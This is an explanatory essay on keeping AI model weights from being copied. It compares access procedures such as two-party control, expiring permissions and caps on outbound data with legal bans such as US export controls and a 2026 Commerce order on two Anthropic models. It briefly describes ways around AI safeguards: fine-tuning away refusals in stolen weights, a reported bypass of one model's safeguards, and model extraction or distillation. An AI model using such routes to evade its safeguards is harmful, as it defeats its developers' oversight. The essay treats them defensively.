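# Controlling who can copy AI model weights: slow procedures compared with legal bans

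## What is being controlled, and the two ways of controlling it

The weights of an AI model are numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is useful. A language model computes its output through a very long chain of multiplications and additions. The architecture fixes the order of these operations, and the weights are the numbers that go into them. After training, the developer has a set of files containing the weights, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the files, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the files and sell only the model's answers, which makes it closed-weight.

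To stop people copying closed weights, a company can make access slow, recorded and dependent on someone's approval, or a government can forbid the transfer and punish whoever makes it. How well either control works depends on who is trying to move the file and exactly what they do with it.

### The file and its copies

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, estimated that storing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes terabytes. It focused on the weights because they hold the results of all the expensive work of making a model. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the file, and computing power to run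 the model. RAND estimated the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or less than $5 for about 750,000 words. These figures are for 2024 models, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running it would remain large even if the estimates were considerably off.

A working model also never exists as a single copy. RAND distinguishes five environments that hold copies. The training cluster writes the weights to disk. Researchers load them to fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower task). The company runs the model for its own staff. It also runs it for paying customers on inference servers, the machines that answer queries, often in a cloud partner's data centre. Sometimes a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. Encryption protects a copy on disk or in transit, but ordinary processors need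 the unencrypted weights in memory to compute. A thief can pick the least protected copy, so, as RAND points out, one extra, less secure copy is enough to undo otherwise comprehensive security.

Most of the developer's safeguards are not in the weights file. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tightened its protections in May 2025, it described classifiers that read users' requests and the model's replies in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material, with further monitoring as a backup. This software runs around the model on the company's servers, so anyone who runs the weights elsewhere runs them without it. The model's trained tendency to refuse some requests is in the weights, so a thief gets that too, but can remove it by fine-tuning. The developer also cannot cut off access to the copy, patch it or recall it.

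Weights are in one respect easier to guard than most secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, chat messages and researchers' heads and can leak in casual conversation. Weights are files in known places, and a terabyte is too much to memorize, so someone has to send them through a cable or carry them out on a device. However, a stolen weight file is ready to use, whereas a stolen training method still requires chips, data and engineers.

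### Copying, exporting and using from a distance

Discussions of "losing" a model run together three acts that call for different controls.

Copying means duplicating the file. Employees do it every day for good reasons, and it need not cross a border or break a law. Exfiltration is the narrower case of moving the data out of the organisation's systems without permission.

Exporting means sending the weights to another country, even if no one steals them. A company that installs its own model in its own data centre abroad has exported it. Export law usually also covers re-export (from one foreign country to another) and transfer to a new user within the same foreign country. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export", even if the file never leaves the building. When the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic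 models in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the order extended to foreign nationals in the United States, including the company's own non-citizen employees.

Remote access means using the model over a network while the file stays where it is. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill that the House passed in January 2026, defines it as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection from somewhere other than the item's location. For years US regulators did not count the nearest equivalent, renting out computing power, as an export. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, their reasoning was that the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the customer. (The phrase "remote access" in that debate mostly concerns chips. Someone who rents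 chips can run any weights they already have, while someone who queries a model uses weights they never hold.)

The distinction matters because the developer's safeguards apply to remote users but not to someone who holds the file. It also matters because a limit on outbound data may stop someone from copying the weights but will not stop a customer in another country from typing questions. The two categories partly overlap, though. RAND lists model extraction (working back towards the weights from the model's answers) and distillation (training another model to imitate those answers) as separate routes of attack, and guarding the file prevents neither because both start from ordinary queries.

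### Friction

Friction is anything that makes a permitted act slower, harder or more visible. It can work in four ways, which fail for different reasons.

A slow procedure can discourage copying by adding effort. An engineer who must plug in a hardware key, write a justification and work through a restricted interface will hesitate to download a full copy of the weights just to save an afternoon. This deters people with a weak motive, but somebody who expects to be paid millions for the file will complete the steps anyway.

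A procedure can delay a request to copy the weights. For example, RAND's benchmark for protection against state-sponsored groups includes a "time-buffered review" of interactions with the weights. The delay is useful only if someone examines the request during the waiting period. Otherwise, the request still succeeds, only later.

A procedure can expose copying by leaving a record that someone may read. A person who knows that the log will include their name may not try to copy the weights. If they do, the log can help investigators reconstruct what happened, but by then the copy exists. So a log that staff watch in real time is a very different control from one they open after an incident, even if the software is identical. RAND's levels reflect this difference, with logging of sensitive interactions at the second level and continuous human monitoring and automated anomaly detection only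 at the third.

A procedure can also set a technical limit. Anthropic's example is a cap on outbound data, which it calls an egress bandwidth control. The cap restricts how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. This stretches the definition, since a low enough cap comes close to making copying impossible, but the cap doesn't forbid anyone from doing anything. Unlike effort, delay and records, it works regardless of the person's motive or fear of being seen. However, it only limits data that passes through it, so it wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

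Many real procedures mix these. Under two-party control, no one can access the weights until a second person approves. This adds effort and delay, and it also creates a witness.

### Prohibition, and the licence in between

A formal prohibition is a legal rule that forbids an act and attaches a penalty, whether or not anything physically prevents it. A law against exporting weights leaves the file exactly as easy to copy as before. What changes is what the person expects to happen next. Write *G* for what the offender gains, *p* for the chance that the authorities notice the act and trace it to the right person, *r* for the chance that they can then lay hands on that person, and *S* for the penalty, in the same units as the gain. For someone who calculates coldly, the ban deters when

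*p* × *r* × *S* > *G*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an employee could sell the weights for $1 million and regards prison as equivalent to losing $20 million. If the chance of detection is 50% and the chance of arrest after detection is 90%, the expected penalty is $9 million, far more than the sale would bring in. If the employee plans to move first to a country that does not extradite, so that *r* falls to 2%, the expected penalty drops to $200,000 and the same sentence no longer deters the sale. Of these factors, legislators control *S* most directly, but they would have to raise it more than fivefold, to above $100 million, to deter the sale again.

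Many people obey a law because it is the law, and a large company with a compliance department will often obey before anyone has estimated *p*. But for people who intend to break the rule, a ban depends on detecting the offence and being able to reach the offender. A government can do only part of this itself, since much of *p* depends on the company's own logs. The penalty also comes after the copy has been made, which is tolerable for offences whose damage is limited or reversible but much less so when a single leak can do lasting damage.

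A licence requirement makes an act unlawful unless an authority approves it first. Applicants face a procedure, with paperwork, a wait and a government record, while anyone who does not apply faces a ban. The June 2026 order, for example, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). To an engineer, a licence and an internal approval step can look alike, since both mean asking and waiting. But a manager under time pressure can waive the company's approval step and cannot waive the government's licence requirement.

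Procedures and bans can exist together or separately. In the table, "ban" means a rule against transferring the weights that applies even to their lawful holder. It doesn't include ordinary laws against theft and computer intrusion, which protect closed weights whether or not there is a ban.

| Case | Typical situation | What stands in the way of a copy | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure and ban | Closed weights behind two-party control; export needs a licence | Approval, delay and data caps beforehand; prosecution afterwards, with logs as evidence | Attackers who can beat the procedure and whom no court can reach |
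| Procedure alone | Closed weights; no export rule for them | The company's own controls | The company can relax them, or lawfully send the weights abroad |
| Ban alone | Closed weights on ordinary office machines; export is a crime | Fear of punishment | Anyone with access can copy at full speed, probably unnoticed |
| Neither | Open-weight model | Nothing | Everything |

The second row is close to the US position at the end of 2026, after regulators formally removed their dedicated export control on model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes this change.

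### Who has to be stopped

The strength of a defence is usually described on RAND's scale, which sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", reproduced by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Class 1 is roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and $1,000. Class 2 is one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. Class 3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and it also includes insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it. Class 4 is a hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and the resources of a state, an operation that the leading cyber powers can mount more than a hundred times a year. Class 5 is a thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years and up to $1 billion. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the classes by number, and each level includes everything below it. RAND's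 wording is more tentative at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet achieve SL5.

A company needs to know more than the budgets of the people concerned, because the effects of friction and bans also depend on people's motives, legal exposure and skill. An employee who carelessly leaves a copy on a laptop or in a misconfigured storage folder gains almost nothing and does not think of it as an offence, so the threat of prison has little effect. Making copying take more effort works well here, as does RAND's second-level rule that weights stay on servers, not local devices.

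Login checks do not help against a malicious insider, because the insider's login is genuine. A second approver helps, as does a log that someone reads. The law also helps, because the company knows the insider's name and address. RAND's SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that reports SL2 is therefore not claiming to be protected against its own staff.

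An outsider with stolen credentials looks like an employee to any system that checks only credentials. RAND expects measures against insiders to reduce this risk too, which seems right for approvals and data caps but less clearly right for records. The name in the log is that of the employee whose account the thief used, and the thief may be anonymous and abroad, so both *p* and *r* are low.

In practice, the ban does not restrain a foreign state's intelligence service, because its officers act on orders and their government will not hand them over. Only the procedure and the engineering can stop them, and RAND is less confident about stopping these attackers than any others. Prosecutors can still use the law against an employee whom the service recruits.

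RAND's scale measures attacks on the organisation, so it does not cover the company's own decisions. The company can publish its weights, install them with a partner overseas or suspend its own approval rules before a product launch, and none of this would count as a breach. Internal friction constrains the company only as long as its managers want it to. The law has much more power over it, because a company has assets, officers and a registered address. When the June 2026 order arrived, Anthropic disabled access to both models for everyone late on a Friday, without anyone first having to detect a violation.

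## Writing a legal ban: what it must define and what happened when it was tried

A ban on transferring weights must define which models it covers, which act it forbids, who may not receive the model, what is exempt and who enforces the ban. The US government has made these choices twice. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on civilian technology, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a published regulation that described a class of weights in technical terms. BIS never enforced it. On 12 June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a private letter that named two of the company's products, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and the department withdrew the letter 18 days later.

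The letter is only partly a precedent for protecting weights. It restricted who could use the models because officials worried that foreign users could get round the safeguards, not because weights had been stolen. But a ban on transferring weights would use the same legal mechanism, so it would face the same drafting problems.

### Which models

Export regulations classify controlled items by codes called Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs). The AI Diffusion Rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the threshold was 10^26 training operations, including any later fine-tuning. The code did not necessarily cover the architecture or the supporting software.

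By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of training text. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, while one with a trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26, above it. In January 2025, BIS did not believe that any existing model met the conditions for control, but it expected some to do so soon.

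With such a threshold, a developer can work out the number of operations before training starts and know whether the rule will apply. But that number measures the computation used in training, which only loosely indicates what a model can do. A developer who finds a more efficient training method can make an equally capable model that stays below the threshold. Outsiders also have to rely largely on the developer's own count.

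BIS also had to decide whose models to cover. US export law normally covers items made in the United States, shipped from there or containing enough American content, and weights that a French company trains in Paris may not meet any of these conditions. BIS therefore added a "foreign direct product rule", which brought foreign weights under US law if the developer trained them on chips or servers that US controls already covered. The rule legally covered most serious developers worldwide, because so many use American chips, but it did not help US prosecutors reach a developer abroad.

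The June 2026 letter named products instead of setting thresholds, so there was nothing to calculate, but it left unclear what a "model" is. Mayer Brown notes that if the controlled item was the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, this was the first time Commerce had treated a model as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item.

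This matters because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, relays Anthropic's description of Fable as the version for general release with safeguards, and Mythos as the same model with some safeguards lifted. On 26 June the department freed Mythos for some users and left Fable restricted. Treating the two differently makes sense for services with different customers, but much less sense for a file, since whoever holds the weights behind one product may hold most of what matters in the other. A rule meant to protect weights should name the weights, including fine-tuned and compressed versions, rather than the products.

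Naming also has to be repeated for every new model. As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and publish them under a temporary classification (0Y521) that applies to every developer.

### Which act

The Diffusion Rule's control on weights covered export, re-export and in-country transfer, all of which involve handing over the weights. The June letter used the same terms, but the government applied them to people who only typed questions and read answers. Mayer Brown read the letter as treating access through an API (the interface that lets other software query a model) as a "release" of controlled technology.

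An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog asked whether a company has "exported" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. BIS had long implied that it has not. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The cloud industry relied on these opinions, and BIS left them on its website.

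There is a reasonable policy argument for the wider reading, but the dispute is about whether Congress has granted the government that power. The officials were worried about a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. A foreign intelligence service can get that help from the model's answers without holding the file, so a ban on moving the file would not prevent this. Congress was considering a bill to grant the wider power at the time, which suggests that many legislators thought the government did not already have it.

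That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House by 369 votes to 22. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), it would let BIS regulate remote access alongside exports, issue licences for it and impose penalties. Senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill, S. 3519. WilmerHale reports that the act had not become law by mid-November 2026, although BIS had lobbied for it. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

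BIS, meanwhile, regulated the related field of rented chips without the act. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes the bureau's aim of stopping customers from getting round chip controls through third countries. The rule works by regulating the hardware. If a data centre that already has the chips begins serving a restricted customer, BIS counts the change of use as a transfer of the chips. WilmerHale doubt that existing law supports all of this. The same approach would be even harder to apply to model queries, because answering a query doesn't change the use or ownership of any controlled object.

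The safer way to draft a ban on the loss of weights is to have it cover only sending the file, installing it on a server abroad and giving someone credentials that let them download it. Queries to the model would need a separate rule, with its own legal basis and exceptions.

### Which recipients

A rule can define forbidden recipients by location, ownership or nationality, and the company needs different information for each. It always knows where it is sending a file. It can find out who owns a corporate customer, but this takes work. The November chip rule, for example, calls for exporters to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers and to treat missing information as a warning sign. Nationality is the hardest to check because the company needs facts about every individual who might access the model, including people it has no contract with.

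The Diffusion Rule based its restrictions mostly on place and ownership. It required a licence for every destination, with a presumption that BIS would refuse applications for countries outside a short list of allies. Mondaq's summary indicates that the rule exempted some permanent employees from its deemed-export requirements, so a company would not have needed a licence for each of them.

The June letter restricted access by nationality. As quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" before Anthropic provided the models to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located. BIS grants such a licence for a particular transaction. The letter expressly included deemed exports, so providing the models to an engineer in San Francisco with a Canadian passport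 counted as an export.

Even the term "foreign person" can be hard to apply. US export regulations normally exclude permanent residents and some refugees from it, so an employer has to know a person's immigration status as well as their citizenship. Many employers have this information for their own staff, but an AI company does not usually have it for its customers. A user's internet address shows at most which country they are in.

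Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Mayer Brown reports Anthropic's explanation that it shut out Americans too because it could not block only foreign persons at short notice. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Greenberg Traurig's briefing shows why sorting the users would have been so difficult. Many people use the model through another company's coding tool, sales platform or automated agent rather than Anthropic's own website, and Anthropic may see only that company's account. If a foreign employee of an American customer typed the request, it would be a deemed export that Anthropic could not recognise. To apply the ban selectively, Anthropic would have needed verified status for its own staff, a way for business customers to vouch for each user, and software that could refuse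 one user's request while answering a colleague's. It had no such system ready that evening, so the ban on foreigners affected everybody.

A selective ban would be easier to apply to weights in this respect. Far fewer people need access to the weights than to the model's answers, and the company employs most of them or has contracts with them. It can check and record the status of a few hundred engineers in advance, which it cannot do for hundreds of millions of users after receiving a letter on a Friday evening. A government that wants a selective ban should either give notice or require the identity checks first.

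### Which exceptions

The Diffusion Rule's main exception was for open weights. ECCN 4E091 did not cover weights a developer had published, and Mondaq's summary lists two further exemptions that followed from this one.

A company could build a closed model on top of published weights and stay exempt if its extra training was small. The limit was 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The 10% limit therefore applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26, it allowed 5 × 10^25.

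The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the strongest open one, and it measured strength by training operations. Write *C* for the operations used to train a closed model and *O* for those used to train the most heavily trained open model. Leaving aside the exemption for models built on open weights, the control applied roughly when

*C* > max(10^26, *O*).

The threshold therefore moved automatically. If any developer in the world published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below that figure would be freed from the control the same day, without a decision by BIS. There is little point in guarding a model when a foreign buyer can download a better one, but the number of training operations is a poor measure of a model's quality. A closed model could be freed from the control because someone had published a larger but much less capable one, and no closed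 models would be freed if someone published an excellent model that had been trained efficiently.

Because published weights were exempt, a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one trusted partner in a country not on the allied list could, on the face of the rule, avoid the control altogether by posting them for everyone. Commercial interest kept most leading developers from doing this. To restrain a company that has decided to give its model away, the licence requirement would have to cover first publication, which raises the free-speech problem discussed below.

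The June letter originally had no exceptions, and the Commerce Department added them through negotiation. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could not tell whether a user was a foreign person, but the annex let it check whether an account belonged to a listed organisation instead. For the previous two weeks, the order had barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's models, and these staff may well have included engineers who could have helped with the safeguards.

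On 30 June the government ended the remaining restrictions, in effect replacing its ban with a set of procedures. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, Frenkel and Swanson reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. In return, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with additional safeguards. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US institutions, according to a July article in the National Law Review.

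### Who enforces it

The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights was never enforced, so no company had to apply for a licence under it. BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month it announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). Drafters can still learn from the rule's definitions, but it provides no evidence on whether a ban on exporting weights deters anyone.

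BIS used a press release and an internal instruction to stop enforcing the control, but the text stayed in the federal regulations for the next year and a half. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The National Law Review's July article warned that BIS could have resumed enforcement without any new rulemaking or notice.

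That uncertainty largely ended on 16 November 2026, when BIS released its rule on remote access to chips, which also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes both ECCN 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights, effective on publication in the Federal Register, then scheduled for 19 November. The new rule regulates chips, servers and rented computing power, but contains no replacement for the control on weights.

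Another chip rule included a narrower restriction on weights. When the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200-class chips to China in January 2026, it required cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. The promise doesn't cover weights trained on other chips. Because the companies want more chips, BIS can punish a broken promise by refusing the next shipment, even when a company's staff are outside the jurisdiction of American courts.

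The June letter was much simpler to enforce, because it went to one American company that could hardly hide a service with so many users. The company was also under pressure to comply, as the title of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* indicates. Its quick compliance is good evidence that a ban works on a visible, law-abiding developer, but it doesn't show whether a ban would stop a thief.

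The courts have not settled whether the directive was lawful. Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington within two weeks to have it set aside, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its statutory powers. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. The government could therefore issue a similar directive, and another company would have to bring the same arguments again.

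### The security case and the objections

The government argued that the models could be diverted, which in export law means ending up with a user or use other than the approved one. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald. Mayer Brown adds that an American company had told senior officials about a way to bypass the safeguards, which reportedly opened up the models' full ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. The firm accepts that the worry had a factual basis, given the abilities reported.

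The letter relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Such a notice, called an "is-informed" letter, takes effect at once and need not be public, which makes it useful in an emergency but difficult for outsiders to check.

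Critics doubted that either provision gave the department such broad authority. The military-intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, and Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Rep. Liccardo's office asked in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the statute requires before it identifies an emerging technology. The objection has some force because consultation, though slow, might have given someone the chance to point out that Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones.

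Anthropic also disputed the facts. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet block every one. It accepted that the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this account, and officials may have known things they did not share with it. But if the bypass was the main problem, a rule based on nationality was a strange way to deal with it, because an American criminal could use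 the same bypass and a foreign agent could use an American's account.

The export curbs also hurt people the government was not worried about. Legion said in its complaint, quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, that it lost "the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously". This is a plaintiff's claim about its own losses and deserves some skepticism, but the disruption to paying customers was real. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could switch off models overnight, it would hurt the economies building on them and the American companies selling them. Customers who fear losing access can switch to models from several Chinese developers, who publish weights that anyone can run at home.

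Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the restrictions before Congress on national security grounds and presented them as a step towards industry standards, according to MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. The later agreement with Anthropic gives this some support, because the company, threatened with a ban, made commitments on monitoring and reporting that covered more than a single bypass. It is impossible to know whether Anthropic would have made them anyway, and it had already been testing the safeguards with the US government before launch.

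The free-speech objection applies most directly to a ban on publishing weights. In the United States, a rule that requires official permission to publish something is called a prior restraint, and courts presume that it violates the First Amendment. In litigation that began in the 1990s over encryption controls, some courts held that source code is protected speech. If weights are speech too, a researcher should not need a licence to post them for others to study.

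The main reply is that weights are functional rather than expressive. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read a trillion numbers and find an argument in them. Courts generally allow more regulation of what a thing does than of the ideas it expresses. The reply is not conclusive, because researchers do examine weights to learn how a model works, and they share modified versions partly to report results. It seems strongest for models with a specific, demonstrated danger and weakest for a licence requirement covering every model above a compute threshold.

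The objection is much weaker when a company sends closed weights to a business partner under a confidentiality agreement, because the company is not addressing the public. It gives no protection to someone who steals weights. BIS exempted published weights from the Diffusion Rule, which avoided the case where the objection is strongest but left publication uncontrolled.

### Once the weights are published

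A ban has to be enforced against the people who hold the weights. While a model is closed, only the developer and a few partners hold them, and the government can write to each one. After publication, everyone who has downloaded the file holds them. Each holder can copy the file again, store it offline or upload it under another name, and many live beyond the reach of US law. Even if the authorities punished 99 out of 100 holders, the remaining one could supply everyone else.

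The National Law Review's July article reports that Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had passed one billion downloads and was the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. There may be fewer than a billion holders, since one person can download a model many times, but no regulator could trace even a small fraction of them.

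Published models are also close enough to the leading closed ones for this to matter. US government evaluators judged in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If that gap holds, a ban on exporting a closed model's weights would delay foreign users from downloading something similar by roughly half a year. That delay may be worthwhile for a model with dangerous abilities, but American law does not control how long it lasts.

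After a model's weights are published, a government can still order hosting sites in its territory to remove them, forbid domestic companies and agencies from using them, and restrict the chips needed to run the model at scale. These measures make the model harder to obtain and use, mainly for people who make little effort to find it.

A drafter also has to define publication. If a thief posts stolen closed weights, an exemption for all publicly available weights might cover them, and a rule with a moving threshold might also release every weaker closed model from control. Limiting the exemption to weights that the owner chose to publish would keep the law in force against the thief and against companies that knowingly use the stolen file, although it would not recover the file.

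## Setting up an access procedure, from request to expiry

No court can undo a leak, so a company has to act before anyone copies the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a procedure that the company calls two-party control. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

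The procedure is a strong defence against an outsider who has stolen one employee's account. It is much weaker against an employee whose job allows them to request access, and Anthropic excluded that threat from its standard.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a model gives garbled answers on a new type of server, and an engineer can find the fault only by inspecting the weights.

The engineer logs in with the security key, a small device that shows the login comes from someone who physically has it. This takes seconds, so it does not discourage or delay anyone with work to do, but it limits who can make a request. A criminal abroad who has tricked the engineer into revealing a password, for example, still lacks the device. The key does not protect against misuse by the engineer, and it offers less protection against a thief who controls the engineer's computer after login. RAND's second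 security level reduces the latter risk by requiring the key for every interaction, or whenever a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check.

Next, the engineer explains why they need the weights. This mainly discourages requests made for convenience, because writing the explanation will make some people realise they could do the job by running the model, without reading the file. If the form asks for the fault report, the model, the planned operation and the time needed, an approver can also compare the request with the engineer's actual work, which is hard to do if the only reason given is "debugging". A dishonest engineer who has a real fault to fix will still pass, because the stated reason is true.

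A second person then approves or refuses the request. The engineer has to wait for a response, but the approver can ask questions before deciding. An approval given months ago would also cover a thief who took over the account yesterday, whereas an approver who has to decide now can call the engineer and discover that the engineer never asked. Anthropic claims that this makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. An approver who agrees to everything out of habit removes most of this benefit.

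Expiry is a technical limit on how long an account can access the weights. Suppose 40 engineers each need the weights for four hours a month. With permanent access, their accounts would be open to misuse for 40 × 720 = 28,800 account-hours in a 30-day month. With permissions that expire after four hours, the total falls to 160 account-hours, 1/180 as many. This helps against a thief who steals an account at a random moment, but much less against an insider, who can choose when to ask for access. Copies made during the four hours remain after the permission expires.

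Finally, the system logs the session, which exposes misuse and may deter it. The log is most useful if it links the reason for access, the approver, and the start and end times to what the engineer did. Software can then raise an alert when someone who asked to inspect one part of a model reads all of it. Expiry also makes the log easier to monitor, because any access outside an approved period is suspicious. Anthropic lists centralised logging with automated analysis and alerts among its controls. RAND recommends telling employees about the monitoring, since it can only deter people who know about it.

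None of these steps limits how much data leaves during an approved session, which is the job of the outbound data cap.

### What has to be in place first

Two-party control protects only the copies it covers, so a company first has to find its copies and reduce their number. At RAND's second security level, the company either prevents staff from making copies that break the rules or regularly searches its network for such copies. At the third, it keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and employees cannot simply make another copy. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve a fixed number of copies for each new data centre.

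Keeping few copies of the weights can conflict with other good practice. A separate RAND list of controls recommends a central inventory of models in use, which helps, but also regular backups of the weights. Each backup is another complete copy and needs the same approvals and logs as the original. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) judges that a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. This may be because fewer copies exist, since a company does not have to install an internal model on all the servers that answer customers.

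The company also has to reduce the number of people who can ask. RAND's third level sets different maximums for different kinds of access:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights in an environment that limits output.
- 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- 20 may make copies.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people a company should authorise to access model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the company drastically cuts that number, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

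A company can avoid some of this conflict by giving staff tools that don't expose the weights. Most people who work with a model need only its output, and researchers who fine-tune it can send data to a service that performs the training and returns limited results. RAND's third level requires an interface of this kind, a strict limit on output, or an isolated room. These restrictions mainly affect people who study the inside of models. RAND notes that many existing workflows don't qualify because they give full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally). A company that simply forbids such research also loses some work aimed at making models safer.

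The last precondition is to protect the code that enforces the approval rules, because somebody could change the rules by editing it. Anthropic said it had introduced extra reviews for some changes to its security infrastructure, cryptographic signatures that show who made each change, and designated teams responsible for critical parts of the code. RAND's third level requires at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code, with no way to force a change through.

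### How the steps compare with RAND's levels

The table shows what RAND adds at each level. A company at a higher level must also meet the requirements below it.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Servers only | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Physically separate systems | A fully isolated network, or special tamper-resistant hardware |
| Who has access | Relevant staff, including the full development team | Maximums of 100, 50 and 20; nobody has permanent access | Stricter vetting and monitoring of people with direct access | Nobody works with the system alone |
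| Sensitive actions | Hardware key | Review by security staff before the action | Interfaces built into specialised hardware | No recovery of lost keys |
| Changes to guarding code | Restricted and recorded | Two approvers | At least 24 hours between proposal and approval | Formal verification of critical hardware |
| Logs | Staff can add entries but not edit them | People check samples; software looks for anomalies | Hardware prevents editing | No separate addition |

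Anthropic's security key matches RAND's second level, and its expiring permissions resemble the third. The second approver doesn't clearly match a level, because Anthropic describes this step as "peer review", whereas RAND's third level has security staff review sensitive actions, which RAND accepts may cause a significant delay. A colleague can better judge whether the engineer needs the weights, while a security reviewer can better recognise an attack and is less likely to be under the same deadline. A company that can arrange both reviews should use both for requests to copy the whole file.

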